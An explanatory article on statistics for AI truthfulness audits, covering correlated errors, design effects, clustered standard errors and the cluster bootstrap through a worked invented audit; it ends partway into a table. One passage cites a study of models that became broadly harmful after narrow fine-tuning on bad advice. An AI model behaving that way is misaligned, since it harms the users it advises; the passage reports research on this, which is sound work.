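# Correlated errors, run-to-run variation and configuration in audits of AI truthfulness

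## What a truthfulness audit estimates and when its answers count as independent

A truthfulness audit estimates how often a language model gives false answers. The auditor draws a set of prompts, gives them to the model and has graders judge each answer true or false. The share of false answers is the estimated falsehood rate. Another set of prompts, or another run of the same set, would have given a slightly different share, so the auditor also calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest falsehood rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95%. If that bound is below a limit fixed in advance, the model passes and the auditor can publish a certificate.

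The idea of certifying AI systems as truthful comes partly from *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. They envisaged adjudication bodies that would rule on individual challenged statements, and certification bodies that would assess whole systems. Their proposed standard was the avoidance of "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A certifier could measure the average number of these over some distribution of inputs. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

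A falsehood rate depends on its denominator. Evans and colleagues list falsehoods per claim, per word, per question and per conversation, and they point out that a per-claim score rewards a system for making many obviously true claims. A system can also avoid stating falsehoods by refusing to answer. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 of 4,000 requests and answers 120 of the rest falsely. Its falsehood rate is 3% of all responses and 4% of the answers it gave. From here on, the unit is the answer, meaning one response to one prompt, and the example below contains no refusals.

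### The simple interval

The example throughout is an invented audit. The auditor draws 400 prompts and puts each to the model 10 times, which gives 4,000 answers. Graders judge 120 of these false. The certificate requires a falsehood rate below 4%. Repeating prompts saves work, because somebody has to write each new prompt and establish its correct answer, whereas another answer to an old prompt requires only running the model and grading the result.

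The estimated rate is 120/4,000, or 3%. To see how far this might lie from the true rate, imagine that the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh prompts. The estimates would scatter around the true rate, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter, roughly the distance by which a typical estimate misses. For scores that can only be 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula:

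standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the estimated rate and n the number of independent observations. The formula is easy to take apart. Score a false answer 1 and a true one 0. The variance of a single score is then p(1 − p). Averaging n scores divides the variance by n, because accidents in one direction partly cancel accidents in the other, and the square root turns the variance back into the units of the rate itself. If the auditor takes all 4,000 answers as independent, the result is

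√(0.03 × 0.97 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 2.5% to about 3.5%. The 95% means that if auditors built many intervals this way, about 95 in 100 would contain the true rate. A certificate that sets only an upper limit needs only an upper bound, and the one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, at 3.4%. The model appears to pass comfortably on either calculation. If the true rate were 4%, the same assumptions imply that fewer than one in a thousand audits would find 120 falsehoods or fewer.

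### Ten answers to one prompt

All of this depends on dividing by n, which is valid only if the answers are independent. Two answers are independent if learning that one is false does not change the chance that the other is false. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs, where covariance measures how far two scores tend to rise and fall together. Independence makes every covariance zero, which gives the simple formula. In the invented audit, each of the 400 prompts has ten answers and therefore 45 pairs of answers, for a total of 18,000 within-prompt pairs. An auditor who uses the simple formula assumes that all these pairs have zero covariance.

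A model's repeated answers to the same question are probably not independent. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and they trace such errors to the human writing that the model learned to imitate. A model that has picked up a superstition from its training text is likely to repeat it when asked again.

The 120 falsehoods could be spread across the prompts in very different ways. Perhaps 120 prompts each produced one false answer and nine true ones, or perhaps 12 prompts produced ten false answers each and the other 388 produced none. The simple formula gives the same interval in both cases because it uses only the totals. But in the second case, all ten answers to any given prompt were true or all ten were false, so the last nine added no information, and the audit is only as informative about the model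 as 400 observations. Miller therefore warns that a standard error computed by pooling repeated answers to the same questions is "inconsistent", in the technical sense that it does not converge on the right value however much data the auditor collects.

Real audits can collect many answers to few questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists at the British charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. If each question was asked once a day, that makes about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions. The repetition helps show whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer to the same question over time, which was one of Full Fact's aims. It does little to show how the chatbot would perform on other questions.

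So the interval of 2.5% to 3.5% is suspect, and so is the apparent pass. How much wider the interval should be depends on the design effect, which is the ratio of the true variance to the variance under independence. An auditor has to estimate the design effect from the data.

### The fixed list and the population behind it

Whether ten answers to one prompt count as independent depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. In NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's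 paper, calls this larger set the "question universe".

The same distinction applies to falsehoods, since the falsehood rate for these 400 prompts is a separate quantity from the rate for the population they stand for. In the earlier case, 12 prompts always produce a false answer and the others never do. The rate for the fixed list is then known to be exactly 3%, and a second audit with the same prompts would find 120 falsehoods again. The rate for the population is still uncertain, because the 400 prompts are only one sample. Another 400 might easily have included 8 such prompts, or 17, and with 17 the estimate would have been 4.25%, over the limit.

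Whether answers count as independent therefore depends on the target. If the auditor is interested only in the fixed list, the prompts are constants, and the only random variation is in what the model generates on each run. Separate runs of one prompt are then independent of each other, and the simple interval is, if anything, too wide, because prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no random variation. If the auditor is interested in the population, the random selection of prompts adds variation too. Drawing a hard prompt affects all ten answers to it, so those answers share their errors and the same interval is too narrow. The two targets would call for the same interval only if every prompt in the population had the same chance of producing a false answer, which is unrealistic.

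NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares several models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of the questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the population of questions behind it. The report also demonstrates mixed-effects models, which narrow the wider intervals but require further assumptions. NIST lets evaluators choose which accuracy to estimate and asks them to state their choice.

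A certificate should normally estimate the falsehood rate for the wider population of questions, not only for the auditor's fixed list. A hospital or ministry that buys access to a model wants to know how it will do on the questions its own staff and clients will ask, and few of those will be on the list. The rate for the list would be enough for someone who only wanted to compare how several models answer those questions. Readers are likely to read a public statement that a model's falsehood rate is below 4% as a claim about the population, so the upper bound has to hold for the population.

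That reading also requires the questions to be a random sample from the question universe, which Miller calls the super-population. Miller assumes that they are, and no formula for the standard error can make it true. Auditors usually write their questions instead. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published the results of testing chatbots with 30 questions they had based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. Google, whose products were among those tested, disagreed with the methodology, and its spokesman called the queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

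The objection is a good one against anyone who treats the remaining quarter as the general failure rate of chatbots. It is much weaker against NPR, which examined how these products handle state propaganda, a population in which such questions are normal by definition. Still, 30 questions selected by researchers are not a random sample even of that population. Evans and colleagues anticipated this problem. They said that the inputs to an evaluation must be highly representative of those the system meets in use, and that hired testers would have to behave exactly as normal users do. They thought this feasible for structured tasks such as customer service but hard for general conversation. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the list of questions is skewed, adding more of the same kind will narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

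### One model, several falsehood rates

An audit estimates the falsehood rate of only one configuration, even if its prompts are a perfect sample. The configuration is everything besides the prompt that shapes the answer: the version of the model and the software that serves it, any setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, the temperature (which controls how often the model picks words or word fragments other than the most probable one), the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), and any access to search or other tools. Changing any of these may change the model's falsehood rate.

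Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through the public ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface that other programs use to query a model. They tested each route with web search on and off. They took 401 prompts from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and SafetyBench, a benchmark of safety questions, and ran each prompt three times in each of the four conditions, collecting 4,812 responses within a week. With search off, the website was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. The differences between the routes were small, about two to three percentage points. Search had a larger effect. It lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it made the website more accurate than the API. Within a single condition, the three runs of a prompt also disagreed on up to 21%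 of the prompts.

In both benchmarks the model chooses among given options on matters of bias and safety, so these figures do not apply directly to falsehoods, but they do give a sense of scale. In the invented audit, the estimate is one percentage point below the limit. If a change of route raised the falsehood rate by two points, the model would be over the limit, and no number of additional prompts in the old configuration would reveal it.

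The ODI (the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that does research on data) tested models on factual questions about UK public services and found that they became less accurate when given examples to follow. Other settings may hardly matter. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of invented facts in conversations of several turns, varied the temperature and found a negligible effect on how often models invented facts. An auditor cannot tell in advance which settings will matter, and a result from one model and one set of questions is a weak guide to others.

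An auditor who queries a model through the API with search off therefore measures the falsehood rate for that configuration only, and would need further tests to estimate it for any other. Evans and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2021, when they wrote that certification requires a guarantee that the deployed system is the same as the certified one. But a developer could deploy the same model that the auditor tested and still change its falsehood rate by switching on search.

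## Identifying which answers share their errors

Before calculating anything, an auditor should work out which answers' errors could be related. This requires only a record of where each answer came from. The record can be a spreadsheet with one row for each answer (4,000 in the invented audit) and a column for each thing two answers might share: the prompt, the fact it asks about, the template or document behind it, the conversation, the day, the grader, and the endpoint (the service address through which the auditor queries the model). When two rows have the same entry in a column, the auditor asks whether an error in one answer makes an error in the other more likely. Statisticians call a group of answers with correlated errors a cluster.

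Errors are correlated for two reasons. Errors in several answers can have a common cause, such as a false statement in the training data or a fault in a search tool. An earlier error can also produce a later one, because a language model generates each word from the text before it, including its own mistakes. Clusters of errors with a common cause can span separate conversations, but an error can only spread to later answers in the same conversation.

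### Claims within one answer

The smallest level is the claims within a single answer, which matters only to auditors who count claims instead of answers. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one further false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore made most of these false claims because they had already given a wrong answer, not because they lacked the knowledge.

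Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size and reached 1.71 at 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model made fewer errors. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. These figures imply that about half of its claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported.

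Some of this could have a common cause, because an answer about an obscure person will contain more errors throughout. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the ratio stayed above 1. This removes the hardest and easiest topics, but the remaining topics can still differ in difficulty. Chakrabarti also used a reference model to adjust the word probabilities between one unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This suggests that many of them were avoidable, although the adjustment may also have prevented errors unrelated to the first.

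Errors also became more frequent towards the end of an answer. In Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model, about 11% of claims at the start of an answer were unsupported on one benchmark, and the rate more than doubled by the end. An auditor who checks only the opening claims will therefore underestimate the error rate. If the auditor checks every claim, each answer should be treated as a cluster. The invented audit scores whole answers, so it doesn't have this problem.

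### Repeated answers to one prompt

Separate runs of a prompt can repeat the same error, even though no run has any memory of the others, because they all start from the same model and the same words. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how often false answers recur. They put 22,267 trivia questions to several open models using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or word fragment). They classed a wrong answer as a "confident" error if the model had given it an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. They randomly selected 1,000 of these errors across Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and ran each question ten more times at various temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, Mistral repeated the same false name 82.6% of the time and Qwen 86.8%. At 0.7 the figures were 68.4% and 72.3%.

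Huang and colleagues are not quite clear about what these are percentages of. They describe the 68.4% in one place as the share of errors that recur under repeated sampling, and in another as the share of repeated answers that contain the same false name. The two could differ a good deal. If 68.4% of the questions produced the same false name every time and the others did so some of the time, the share of answers would be higher than 68.4%.

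The selection of the questions matters more. Each had already produced a false answer to which the model gave a very high probability, so that answer was likely to recur. In the main comparison, such confident errors made up 1,366 of Mistral's 12,971 wrong answers (10.5%) and 1,768 of Qwen's 13,761 (12.8%). The repetition figures do not cover the other wrong answers, which the models gave with less certainty and which would probably vary more. An auditor who applied the 70% figure to all false answers would probably overestimate how often they recur.

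For the questions that Huang and colleagues did select, though, the figures understate how reliably the answers were wrong, because a different false name is still a false answer in a truthfulness audit. At a temperature of 0.7, the correct name appeared in only about 7% of Mistral's repeated answers and 6% of Qwen's, so most answers that departed from the original error presumably contained another.

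An auditor can make a similar check without selecting confident errors, by counting, for every false answer, how many of the other nine answers to the same prompt are also false. If the answers were independent, the share of these other answers that are false would be close to the overall rate, which is 3% in the invented audit. If 12 prompts produced all 120 falsehoods, the share would be 100%.

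Grading can also produce shared errors. Huang and colleagues had two annotators recheck 500 of the confident errors, and 493 were real. Two of the other seven were correct answers under a name missing from the answer key, a category that includes spellings such as "Khalil Gibran" for "Kahlil Gibran". Such mistakes were rare, but one missing spelling can cause all ten answers to a prompt to be marked as falsehoods. In the invented audit, one such prompt would account for 10 of the 120.

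### Wordings, templates and source facts

An auditor can turn 100 questions into 400 by rewording or translating them. This takes little work because the auditor already knows the correct answers. But suppose a model has learned that two countries signed a treaty in 1951, when they signed it in 1953. "When did they sign the treaty?" and "In which year did the treaty come about?" will probably both produce the wrong date, and so may the French version. Answers to different versions of a question are probably less correlated than answers to identical prompts, since wording has some influence, but they are still not independent.

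Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) faced the same issue in *GYROval* when they gave eleven models identical scenarios in English and Russian. They took the scenario as the unit of analysis, an approach that also applies to audits of truthfulness. Their benchmark measures cultural values and has no correct answers, so it provides no evidence about shared falsehoods.

Questions built from the same template can share errors even when their correct answers differ. PopQA, one of the two question sets that Huang and colleagues used, consists of 12,509 questions generated from database entries of the form subject, relation, object. Questions about the same relation, such as who directed a film, may differ only in the name inserted. If the wording is ambiguous, or if the model is poor at that kind of fact, the errors will be concentrated in one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and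 Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about safety benchmarks, whose prompts are often generated from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases.

Prompts that look quite different can have linked errors if they depend on the same fact. If a government has replaced one welfare benefit with another and the model's training data predates the change, questions about who is eligible, how much the benefit pays and where to apply may all produce false answers. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists outdated or false training data among the causes of hallucination, because the model learns a wrong association between sequences of words. It also mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model learns an association in one direction but fails when a question reverses it. For example, a model might correctly name the author of a book but not name the book when given the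 author. So two questions about one fact do not always fail together. If their errors are nearly unrelated, putting them in one cluster will usually widen the interval only slightly, whereas leaving out a real link would make it too narrow.

Auditors who write their own prompts can record each one's template and source as they write. If they use somebody else's list, they have to reconstruct these details, and software that scores text similarity can help. Kaur used two such measures, based on shared words and sentence meaning, to compare 9,089 real user queries with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as strongly as they resembled the real queries. Kaur wanted to show that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but the same measures will also find near-duplicates within a list. They can easily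 miss questions that depend on the same fact but share few words, so somebody still has to read the prompts.

### Turns within a session and answers from one day

A session is one conversation, in which the model receives its earlier answers as part of the text it continues. If it invents a deadline for tax returns in the second turn, it may well calculate penalties from that deadline in the fourth. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* attributes this to learned associations, with a false premise or a series of wrong answers in the conversation strengthening the link to further false output.

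Huang and colleagues ran a two-turn test in which they showed a model its first answer and asked whether it was correct. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 308 of 324 confident errors survived this review. The model also failed to keep almost a fifth of its confident correct answers, so the extra turn created new failures. A follow-up question is no substitute for asking the original question in a new conversation. It is harder to tell how much the conversation itself made the errors persist, because they were again selected for high confidence, and many might have recurred there too.

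Answers depend on each other most strongly when a tester chooses each question in response to the last answer. Kaur argues that an expert who issues a hundred such probes "has run one trial, not a hundred". To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with nothing carried over. The argument concerns attempts to elicit harmful output, but it applies equally to fact checking. If a fact checker notices a weak spot and gets twenty false answers by continuing to ask about it, those answers are evidence of one weakness.

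Answers collected on the same day through the same endpoint depend on the same state of the service. An unannounced model update or an afternoon's failure of the search tool could change every answer from that period. If the auditor runs the first 200 prompts on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, a fault on Tuesday will look like a difference between prompts. The auditor can prevent this by running the prompts in random order and spreading the repeated answers to each prompt over several days. Full Fact's daily questioning has the advantage of covering different days. An audit done in a single afternoon cannot show how much the falsehood rate varies between days.

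### Choosing the clustering unit

The interval has to reflect only what could have turned out differently in another audit of the same design, so an auditor doesn't have to group all the answers together just because they come from the same model and may be linked in many other ways. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule from the econometrician Alberto Abadie and his co-authors that the need to cluster depends on how the researcher drew the sample (and, in an experiment, assigned the treatments), and that correlation within groups is not enough on its own to require it.

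An auditor who draws questions independently and at random need not cluster them by topic, even when errors within a topic have a common cause. Suppose 60 of 400 questions drawn this way from a hospital's log concern drug doses, on which the model is weak. Another 400 would contain a similar number about doses, perhaps 52 or 67, and the ordinary formula for independent prompts already accounts for that variation.

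Suppose the auditor instead picks 20 topics at random from a catalogue of several hundred and writes 20 questions on each. The audit then includes either all 20 questions on drug doses or none, depending on whether that topic is picked, so the topic is the cluster. If the auditor covers every topic in the catalogue and draws questions at random within each, chance doesn't affect which topics appear, so the prompt is again the unit.

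Levels are often nested: repeated answers belong to a prompt, and several prompts belong to a document. The auditor should then cluster at the outermost level at which they made a random draw. A calculation that treats documents as clusters allows for any pattern of correlation within a document, including the correlation among ten answers to one prompt, so the inner levels need no separate correction. The invented audit could have obtained its 400 prompts in several ways:

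| How the auditor obtained the 400 prompts | Cluster | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Drew 400 questions individually from a log | Prompt | 400 |
| Covered all 20 services of a ministry and drew 20 questions at random for each | Prompt | 400 |
| Drew 100 facts and worded each in four ways | Fact | 100 |
| Drew 50 conversations of eight turns each | Conversation | 50 |
| Drew 40 documents and wrote ten questions from each | Document | 40 |

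All five designs yield 4,000 answers. In the fourth, the ten runs of a conversation belong to the same cluster because they repeat the same questions. Clustering at the outermost level produces fewer clusters, and methods for clustered data become unreliable when clusters are few. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50.

If the auditor runs every prompt on every day, days do not fit into this hierarchy, because neither prompts nor days are nested in the other. Clustering by prompt will then not account for a fault that affects all prompts on one day. The auditor should compare the daily falsehood rates separately and investigate any day that stands out.

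*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of unit can affect a confidence interval. Nadaf studied models that became broadly harmful after training on bad advice in a narrow field, and collected 2,100 answers from three training runs. The answers came from only 83 prompts, and eight of those supplied more than half of them. Nadaf therefore used the prompt as the unit. The harmful share was 27.7%, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. The simple formula, which assumes that all 2,100 answers are independent, would have given 25.8% to 29.6%.

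### False answers and prompts with a false answer

Auditors sometimes report the share of prompts that produced at least one false answer instead of the share of answers that are false. The two can differ widely. The 120 false answers in the invented audit are 3% of all answers. If each came from a different prompt, 30% of prompts have a false answer, but if they all came from 12 prompts, only 3% do.

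The share of prompts that produce at least one false answer also depends on how often the auditor repeats them. A prompt with a 10% chance of a false answer on each run has a 41% chance of producing at least one over five runs, and a 65% chance over ten. An auditor could therefore raise this share by running the same prompts more often, even though the model and the expected share of false answers would stay the same.

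Kaur found this ambiguity in the model card (the developer's published document on a model's properties and tests) for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The test concerned harmful output rather than falsehoods. According to Kaur, Anthropic used 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,640 answers. In four cases, the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison. Four out of 328 prompts is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt.

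The card does not give the rate of harmful answers. The 4 is a number of prompts and the 1,640 is a number of answers, so dividing one by the other does not give that rate. If one harmful answer out of five was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The card also reports that for one of the four prompts, the model failed in about half of its sampled answers. This suggests that errors are correlated within that prompt, but the total number of harmful answers is still unknown.

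Kaur argues that a claim about deployment should concern the rate per answer, because users receive answers, not prompts. This is right for a truthfulness certificate, since someone who asks a question once wants to know the chance that the reply is false. The share of prompts that produce at least one false answer is more useful where people can retry until the model fails, as an attacker would, or where thousands of people ask the same question and even an occasional falsehood will reach some of them. Publishing the number of answers and false answers for each prompt would let readers calculate both figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful output, and none with the information about dependence needed to interpret it.

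## Calculating the design effect and widening the interval

Once the answers are grouped into clusters, the width of the interval depends on how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. When ρ is 0, a false answer to a prompt doesn't make another false answer to it more likely, and when ρ is 1, the answers to each prompt are either all true or all false. In the invented audit, ρ is 0.6, and each prompt is a cluster of ten answers because the auditor drew the 400 prompts individually.

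### Deriving the design effect

As before, score a false answer 1 and a true one 0. Each score then has variance p(1 − p), or σ² for short. If the model answers a prompt m times, the sum of the scores is the number of false answers, and its variance is the m separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each has covariance ρσ², because a correlation is here the covariance divided by the variance. Therefore

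variance of one prompt's number of false answers = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The auditor drew k prompts independently of each other, so the variance of the total is k times this amount. The estimated rate is the total divided by n = km, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the estimated rate = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor σ²/n is the variance from the simple formula, and the expression in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces it to Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys that sampled people within neighbourhoods. The design effect ranges from 1, when the answers are unrelated, to m, when every repeat is a copy of the first answer.

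With ten answers per prompt and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The effective sample size is therefore 4,000/6.4 = 625 independent answers. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by a factor of √6.4, or about 2.5, from 0.27 to 0.68 percentage points. The 95% interval widens from 2.5%–3.5% to about 1.7%–4.3%, and the one-sided upper bound rises from 3.4% to 4.1%.

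The model no longer passes. The estimate is still 3%, and the true rate may well be below 4%, but the audit does not show this with the required confidence.

### The ceiling on repeated answers

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect and rearranging gives

effective sample size = km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] = k/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size rises towards a limit of k/ρ. Collecting more answers to the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of each prompt's falsehood rate, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the auditor drew unusually hard or easy prompts.

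For 400 prompts and ρ = 0.6, the ceiling on the effective sample size is 667. The invented audit reaches 625 with ten answers per prompt, and a hundred per prompt, or 40,000 answers, would raise that only to 662. If the estimate stayed at 3%, the upper bound would be 4.09% even at the ceiling, so repeating these 400 prompts more times would not get the model under the limit. Whether the auditor should have bought fewer repeats and more prompts depends on what each costs, which the section on budgets covers.

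### Estimating ρ from the answers

The auditor has to estimate ρ from how the false answers are spread across the prompts. Suppose 6 prompts produced ten false answers each, 20 produced three each and the other 374 produced none, for a total of 120.

The auditor can quickly estimate the correlation, ρ, from the check described earlier, which counts, for each false answer, how many of the other nine answers to its prompt are also false. For each of the 60 false answers from the six worst prompts, all nine are false, and for each of the other 60, two are. That makes 660 out of 1,080, or 61%. This share should be about p + ρ(1 − p), and solving 0.61 = 0.03 + 0.97ρ gives ρ ≈ 0.6.

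The more common method compares variances. Each prompt has its own chance of producing a false answer, and separate runs of a prompt are correlated because they have this chance in common. The correlation therefore equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ = between-prompt variance / (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

The auditor calculates the sample variance of the ten scores for each prompt and averages these variances over all prompts to get the within-prompt variance. The variance is zero for the 380 prompts whose answers all agree and 0.233 for each of the 20 mixed ones, so the average is 0.0117. The variance of the 400 prompt averages is 0.0186, which slightly overstates the real differences between prompts because an average of only ten answers is subject to chance. The auditor subtracts the chance part, 0.0117/10, which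 leaves 0.0175. The estimate of ρ is then 0.0175/(0.0175 + 0.0117), again about 0.6. Skipping the subtraction would change the estimate little here, but with two or three answers per prompt it would make ρ much too high. The subtraction sometimes leaves a negative number, in which case auditors usually set ρ to zero.

The estimate of ρ rests on few prompts, since only 26 of the 400 produced any falsehood. If three of the six worst prompts had produced no false answers and ten more prompts had produced three each, there would still be 120 falsehoods, but ρ would be 0.4, the design effect 4.6 and the upper bound 3.95%, just low enough to pass. With an estimated falsehood rate of 3%, the model passes whenever ρ is below about 0.45. This is another reason to publish the number of false answers for each prompt, so that others can check ρ.

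### Unequal numbers of answers

Clusters may differ in size, for example because some runs failed or because the auditor clusters by document and the documents yielded different numbers of questions. Anglin, following Kish, considers the average cluster size a reasonable approximation to m, and it works when sizes differ moderately. The same derivation with unequal sizes replaces m more exactly with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of answers. This figure is never below the ordinary average because it gives large clusters more weight.

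The difference can be large. Suppose the auditor runs 200 prompts twice each and the other 200 prompts 18 times each. The average is still ten, so with ρ = 0.6 the approximation still gives a design effect of 6.4. The exact replacement for m is 16.4, which gives a design effect of 10.2. The 4,000 answers are then equivalent to 391 independent ones, fewer than the 400 the auditor would get by asking each prompt once. This happens because the pooled rate depends mostly on the 200 prompts that were run 18 times.

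If the auditor calculates a falsehood rate for each prompt and then averages the 400 rates, the effective sample size rises to about 560. Giving each prompt equal weight is reasonable when the number of repeats was arbitrary. Equal weighting is less suitable for documents if the large ones also account for more of users' questions, because the average over documents would then be a different quantity from the rate per answer.

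### The clustered standard error

An auditor can also calculate the standard error directly, without estimating ρ. Miller gives this formula for the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE(simple)² + (1/n²) × Σ(c) Σ(i) Σ(j≠i) (s(i,c) − s̄)(s(j,c) − s̄) ]

Here s(i,c) is the score of answer i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all n scores. The first term, SE(simple)², is the variance under independence. The triple sum takes every answer i paired with every other answer j in the same cluster c, and adds up the products of their deviations from s̄. Each product is positive if both answers are false or both are true, and negative if only one is true, so the sum measures how much scores in the same cluster vary together. The factor 1/n² converts the sum to the scale of the rate. Pairs from different clusters are left out because the formula assumes that clusters are independent.

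In the invented audit, the first term is 0.0000073. A pair of false answers contributes 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94 to the triple sum, and a pair of true ones 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The six prompts that always failed contribute 508, the 20 mixed prompts 89 and the 374 others 30, for a total of about 628. Dividing by 4,000² gives 0.0000392. The two terms add to 0.0000465, and the square root is 0.0068, or 0.68 percentage points. This matches the standard error from the design effect. The six prompts that always failed account for about four-fifths of the extra variance.

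When every prompt has the same number of answers, there is a shorter way. Include the pairs of each answer with itself, which are what the first term measures. The sum for one prompt is then the square of its summed deviations. Since the deviations of m answers add up to m times the deviation of their average, the whole formula reduces to

SE(clustered)² = (1/k²) × Σ(c) (s̄(c) − s̄)²

where s̄(c) is the average for prompt c. This is the ordinary squared standard error for k independent observations, except that the ordinary one has k(k − 1) in place of k². With 400 prompts the difference is negligible. So an auditor can reduce each prompt's ten answers to one number, its falsehood rate, and apply the textbook formula for a mean to the 400 numbers. Miller recommends this for repeated answers. The result needs no further correction, because the correlation within each prompt is already reflected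 in how much the averages vary.

Unlike 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the clustered formula does not require every pair within a cluster to have the same correlation, so it also works for a document whose ten questions include four about one fact and six about others. The design effect is still useful for planning an audit, when there are no answers yet, and for showing readers how much information the repeats added.

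### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The auditor draws 400 prompts at random from the 400 in the audit, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some prompts appear twice or more and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, the auditor includes all ten of its answers, because drawing single answers would break up the clusters and reproduce the interval that was too narrow. The auditor then calculates the falsehood rate of this sample and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The confidence interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting rates. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library with a function that does this.

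For the invented audit, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of about 1.8% to 4.4%, which extends further above 3% than below it. This is because an artificial sample can include nine or ten copies of the always-false prompts, which raises the rate a lot, but it can't include fewer than zero. The formula's interval is symmetrical, so it doesn't reflect this skew.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. For a plain falsehood rate from 400 prompts, the two intervals differ little. The bootstrap is more useful for a rate that weights prompts by how often people ask them, or for another statistic with no convenient formula.

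A variant, the hierarchical bootstrap, draws prompts and then redraws the answers within each, which adds variation and widens the interval. Anglin compared the methods in simulations in which a classifier labelled texts by several authors with 90% accuracy and ρ of about 0.1. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, intervals from a slightly adjusted cluster bootstrap contained the true accuracy 91.7% of the time, and those from a hierarchical bootstrap with the same adjustment 94.7%. With only about three texts per author, the hierarchical intervals tended to be too wide. In the invented audit, the hierarchical bootstrap would make the interval about 3% wider. The methods differ more when there are few clusters. The formulas also become unreliable then, as they do when the falsehood rate is close to zero.

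### Measured design effects

Several studies have measured design effects for language models. Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks: DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in ten languages. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked chatbots to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of industrial maintenance with questions generated from 118 engineers' rules. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had models grade the same answers repeatedly.

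| Study | What the cluster shares | Answers per cluster | Design effect | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
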